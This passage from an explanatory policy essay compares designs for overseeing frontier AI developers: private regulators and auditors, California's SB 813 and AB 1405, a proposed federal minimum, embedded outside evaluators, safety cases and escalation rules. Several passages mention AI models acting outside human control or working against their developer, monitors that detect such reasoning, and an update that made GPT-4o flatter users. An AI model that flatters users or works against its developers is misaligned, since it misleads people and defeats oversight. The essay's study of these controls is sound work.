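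Suppose the government adopts Marlin's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 prohibited requests. One private regulator might require its approval before each model is released, while another might monitor models in use and fine developers that exceed the limit. The government would supervise the regulators and could remove any whose clients kept exceeding the limit.

Developers could choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Government supervision prevents this only if officials can tell good regulators from bad ones. If a careless regulator's clients have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, that regulator has a 90 percent chance of a clean record after five years. In a revised version, *Regulatory Markets*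 (2023), Hadfield and Clark say they don't expect the approach to work in all circumstances.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would check whether developers met a "heightened standard of care". Developers that met it would be protected from tort lawsuits over their users' misuse of their models, but would still have to obey other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

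This trade gives developers a clear standard in advance, whereas a court decides what was careful enough only after someone gets hurt. But protection from lawsuits is most valuable to developers where lawsuits already work. If Tidewater expects to pay $200 million for misuse of Marlin, it will spend $50 million on better safeguards to avoid those claims. Victims then lose their compensation, and the private body has to replace all the pressure that lawsuits provided. If victims can rarely trace an attack to Marlin, Tidewater might expect to pay only $10 million and would have little reason to join.

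After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Ball returned to the subject in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He rejected a drug-style licence because he thought no single agency could understand such a wide range of risks, and that an agency with this role would hold too much power. He wanted private organisations to verify developers' safety claims and government specialists to test models for dangers to national security.

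### Covering the company instead of the model

A law also has to specify what it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering whole companies, for instance any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's vetoed 2024 bill instead covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems by spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at programming than many frontier models, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

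They compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Similarly, a developer's security and its internal use of models can matter as much as any one model's abilities.

If the rules cover the company, defining a "new" model also matters less. A developer would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called that decision a new model, an update or a change in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a requirement to bring in independent auditors for the riskiest decisions, but they don't endorse it.

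A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Smaller developers are a harder problem, because the threshold would not cover companies well behind the frontier even if they could build models that help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

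### What California signed

California's SB 813 began as a version of Ball's trade. The March 2025 text would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, if a state-designated private body had certified its model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) argued that immunity discourages care and forces victims to absorb losses they did not cause. It also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifying body. According to BillTrack50, a later version replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut.

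Neither protection survived in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Under that law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Tidewater could show a court its good audit, and the court could still find Tidewater careless. This seems a sensible compromise, because the developer gets some credit for the audit but still has a reason to worry about what the auditor missed.

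The law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the arrangement as voluntary. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These may accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An earlier draft would have set up a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law instead has working groups to help identify standards, and it sets no performance benchmark of its own.

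Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that California must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and that after that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

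The two laws should improve the supply of auditors but create no demand for audits. Illinois creates that demand, but its first audits are due to begin a year before California's register has to open.

### A federal minimum with assigned auditors

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a stricter design in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for five areas of risk: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, and models that act outside human control. Developers would write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but these would have to meet the federal standards. The regulator could raise the level of protection but never lower it.

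In ARI's design, private auditors could eventually help judge whether a developer has followed its framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would let licensed private auditors assess both twice a year.

Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do all the work at first, because no healthy market for auditors exists yet. Once an area had enough qualified auditors, each developer would also choose a private auditor. In the last phase, two private auditors would examine each developer in each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between the two auditors' reports would lead to further review. This arrangement is promising given the evidence from Gujarat's factories, because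 a lenient auditor would know that another auditor, not chosen by the developer, was examining the same thing.

A developer would not normally need permission to deploy a model. But each framework must specify when the developer has to stop, and ARI says that if people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should halt until they resolve it. In a disputed case, the developer would have to wait, as it would under pre-approval. This could give examiners considerable power, since they could start a dispute by objecting.

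For dangers the standards don't cover, senior officials could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, or to recall a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, officials would have had to defend the Claude Fable 5 directive before a judge. But an official who has just learned of an unfamiliar danger may not have substantial evidence within 72 hours.

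| Design | Fixed in advance | What still needs a yes | Who checks | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Results, set by the government | Whatever the private regulator decides to approve | Private regulators | The private regulator acts; a lax one can be removed |
| Private governance | A heightened standard of care | Only the protection from lawsuits | Private bodies, overseen by the government | It loses the protection |
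| Company-level regulation | Which companies must report, and on what | Nothing, unless lawmakers add it | Left open | Left open |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria and conduct rules for auditors | An auditor's status, but no deployment | Auditors that the developer chooses to hire | Ordinary lawsuits |
| ARI's federal minimum | Minimum standards for five areas | Deployment while a safeguard is in dispute | The government, later with private auditors | Penalties, a halt or a recall |

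Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for something closer to pre-approval. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, he proposed mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with a power to block or reverse releases that fail.

### Evaluators inside the company

A check at public release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

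Anthropic made an awkward first choice in Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

The next arrangement was much better. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, were working in its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to a few categories such as customer data and model design. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information agreed beforehand, and METR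 can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with only METR at the top. Evaluators in the middle see less but can publish freely. Those at the bottom, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

These terms were in doubt until shortly before the announcement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

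On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise because OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs.

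Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that someone skipped a test, Apollo might have to find a record of this before reporting it, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

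Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access well but its authority poorly. A bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't stop a release. METR's influence comes from knowing more than other outsiders and being able to publish.

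### Safety cases during training

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should need a safety case to continue a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil platform after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

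Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward a model for working against its developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If the evidence for one claim turns out to be weak, a reviewer can see how much the conclusion depended on it, which a list of test scores doesn't show.

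Requiring the safety case during training would make the developer stop and think before there is a more capable model that someone could misuse or steal. How much this helps depends on who has to accept the safety case. If the developer's own managers accept it, the requirement is a rule about internal procedure that an auditor can check later, but if an outsider must accept it, the training run needs pre-approval.

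A safety case can also become a formality. A British Nimrod military aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for so long. A developer with several successful models could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

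### When a routine case needs a review

Under many of these designs, a routine decision receives closer examination if something about it is unusual. The 2025 version of SB 813 required certifying bodies to say which updates would need a new certificate. ARI would let incident reports and whistleblowers trigger an examination. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials then let most deals proceed and investigate a few in depth.

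For frontier AI, a simple escalation rule would let a deployment proceed on benchmarks unless it crosses a danger threshold, nobody could reverse it, or a recent audit of the developer found a serious problem. Any of the three would require individual review. To see when a review is worthwhile, let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm that a review would prevent if it is, and c the cost of reviewing a sound model. The overseer should review the deployment if

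qH > c

Suppose a dangerous release would do $10 billion of harm if nobody withdrew it, and a reviewer stops 70 percent of dangerous models. As in the previous section's example, auditors catch 56 percent of the dangerous models that are released, after a fifth of the harm has occurred. Audits alone would leave about $5.5 billion of expected harm from each dangerous model, and adding a review would prevent 70 percent of this, or $3.9 billion. If the developer publishes the weights, late audits don't help, and a review would prevent $7 billion.

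If holding back a sound model for six months costs $100 million, a one-month review costs about $17 million in delay. A 10 percent chance of wrongly holding the model for six months adds an expected $10 million, for a total of about $27 million. Delaying a minor update would cost less, perhaps $2 million.

| Tidewater's decision | Chance of danger | Expected harm prevented by review | Cost of review | Result |
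|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update to Marlin | 1 in 10,000 | $0.4 million | $2 million | Proceeds on benchmarks |
| New model near a hacking threshold | 1 in 50 | $77 million | $27 million | Review |
| Safer model, kept on Tidewater's servers | 1 in 200 | $19 million | $27 million | Proceeds on benchmarks |
| The same safer model, with published weights | 1 in 200 | $35 million | $27 million | Review |

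For the minor update, Tidewater reruns its tests, confirms that Marlin is still within every limit, and releases it. The overseer should compare the results with those from the last full review, not just the last update.

The new model is harder to classify. Suppose the threshold is success in 50 percent of simulated attacks on a company's network, and the model succeeds in 43 of 100. It seems to be below the threshold, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 33 to 53 percent. A good rule would compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold and send the model to review. This would give Tidewater a reason to test more, because if it ran 1,000 attempts and the rate stayed at 43 percent, the interval would narrow to about 40 to 46 percent and the model could proceed.

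The last two rows describe the same model. It needs a review only if Tidewater publishes the weights, because nobody could withdraw the model after that. The reviewer would have to test it without its safeguards.

A bad audit affects every later decision about a developer's models. If auditors find that Tidewater has been skipping tests, the overseer might raise its estimate of the danger in a typical new model from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The expected harm that a review prevents then rises from $4 million to $39 million, so the overseer should review each new model individually until Tidewater fixes the problem. The prospect of these reviews also gives Tidewater a strong incentive to run its tests. If it makes four major releases a year and each review causes a month's delay that loses it $50 million, the reviews would cost it $200 million a year, or 200 times California's maximum fine.

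### Who decides that a case is routine

The developer usually knows first what has changed, so it has the first chance to describe a deployment as routine. Boeing used a similar opportunity with the 737 MAX. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee quoted meeting notes from 2013 in which Boeing recommended treating MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because describing it as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training.

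Companies also respond to the thresholds. In 2001, Congress raised the deal size above which American companies must notify the government of a merger. The economist Thomas Wollmann later found that mergers between competitors became more common among deals that no longer needed notification, but not among those that still did. AI developers might likewise design releases to stay just under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it.

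An overseer can make this harder by giving the most important test to someone the developer didn't choose, such as ARI's assigned auditor. It can also treat missing evidence as a reason for review, so that Tidewater gains nothing by failing to test. Embedded evaluators are in a good position to notice a false description, since they can see what engineers changed and how the engineers describe it to each other. But the evaluators would need the right to tell the overseer without the developer's permission.

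The overseer could also check a random sample of routine cases. If Tidewater gains $50 million by avoiding a month's review, and the overseer checks one routine case in five and always recognises a false claim, the penalty must be at least $250 million to deter Tidewater from making one. A false claim should be easier to detect than a dangerous model, because the auditor only has to compare what Tidewater declared with what it released.

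None of these measures helps with a danger for which nobody has set a threshold. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, for instance, would have passed as routine under almost any escalation rule. The overseer therefore needs some power to review a case just because something about it seems wrong. A short notice period before each release would give officials, auditors and worried employees a chance to raise concerns.

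Officials could misuse this power too, even with good intentions. The public will probably blame them more for a disaster they allowed than for a useful model they delayed, so they have a reason to review almost everything. If they have 200 weeks of expert time a year, they can spend 20 weeks on each of 10 cases but only five on each of 40. An annual limit on discretionary reviews, with written reasons for each, would make them save the power for the cases that worry them most. The limit shouldn't apply to the publication of model weights, because officials who mistakenly allow it can't reverse it the following year.
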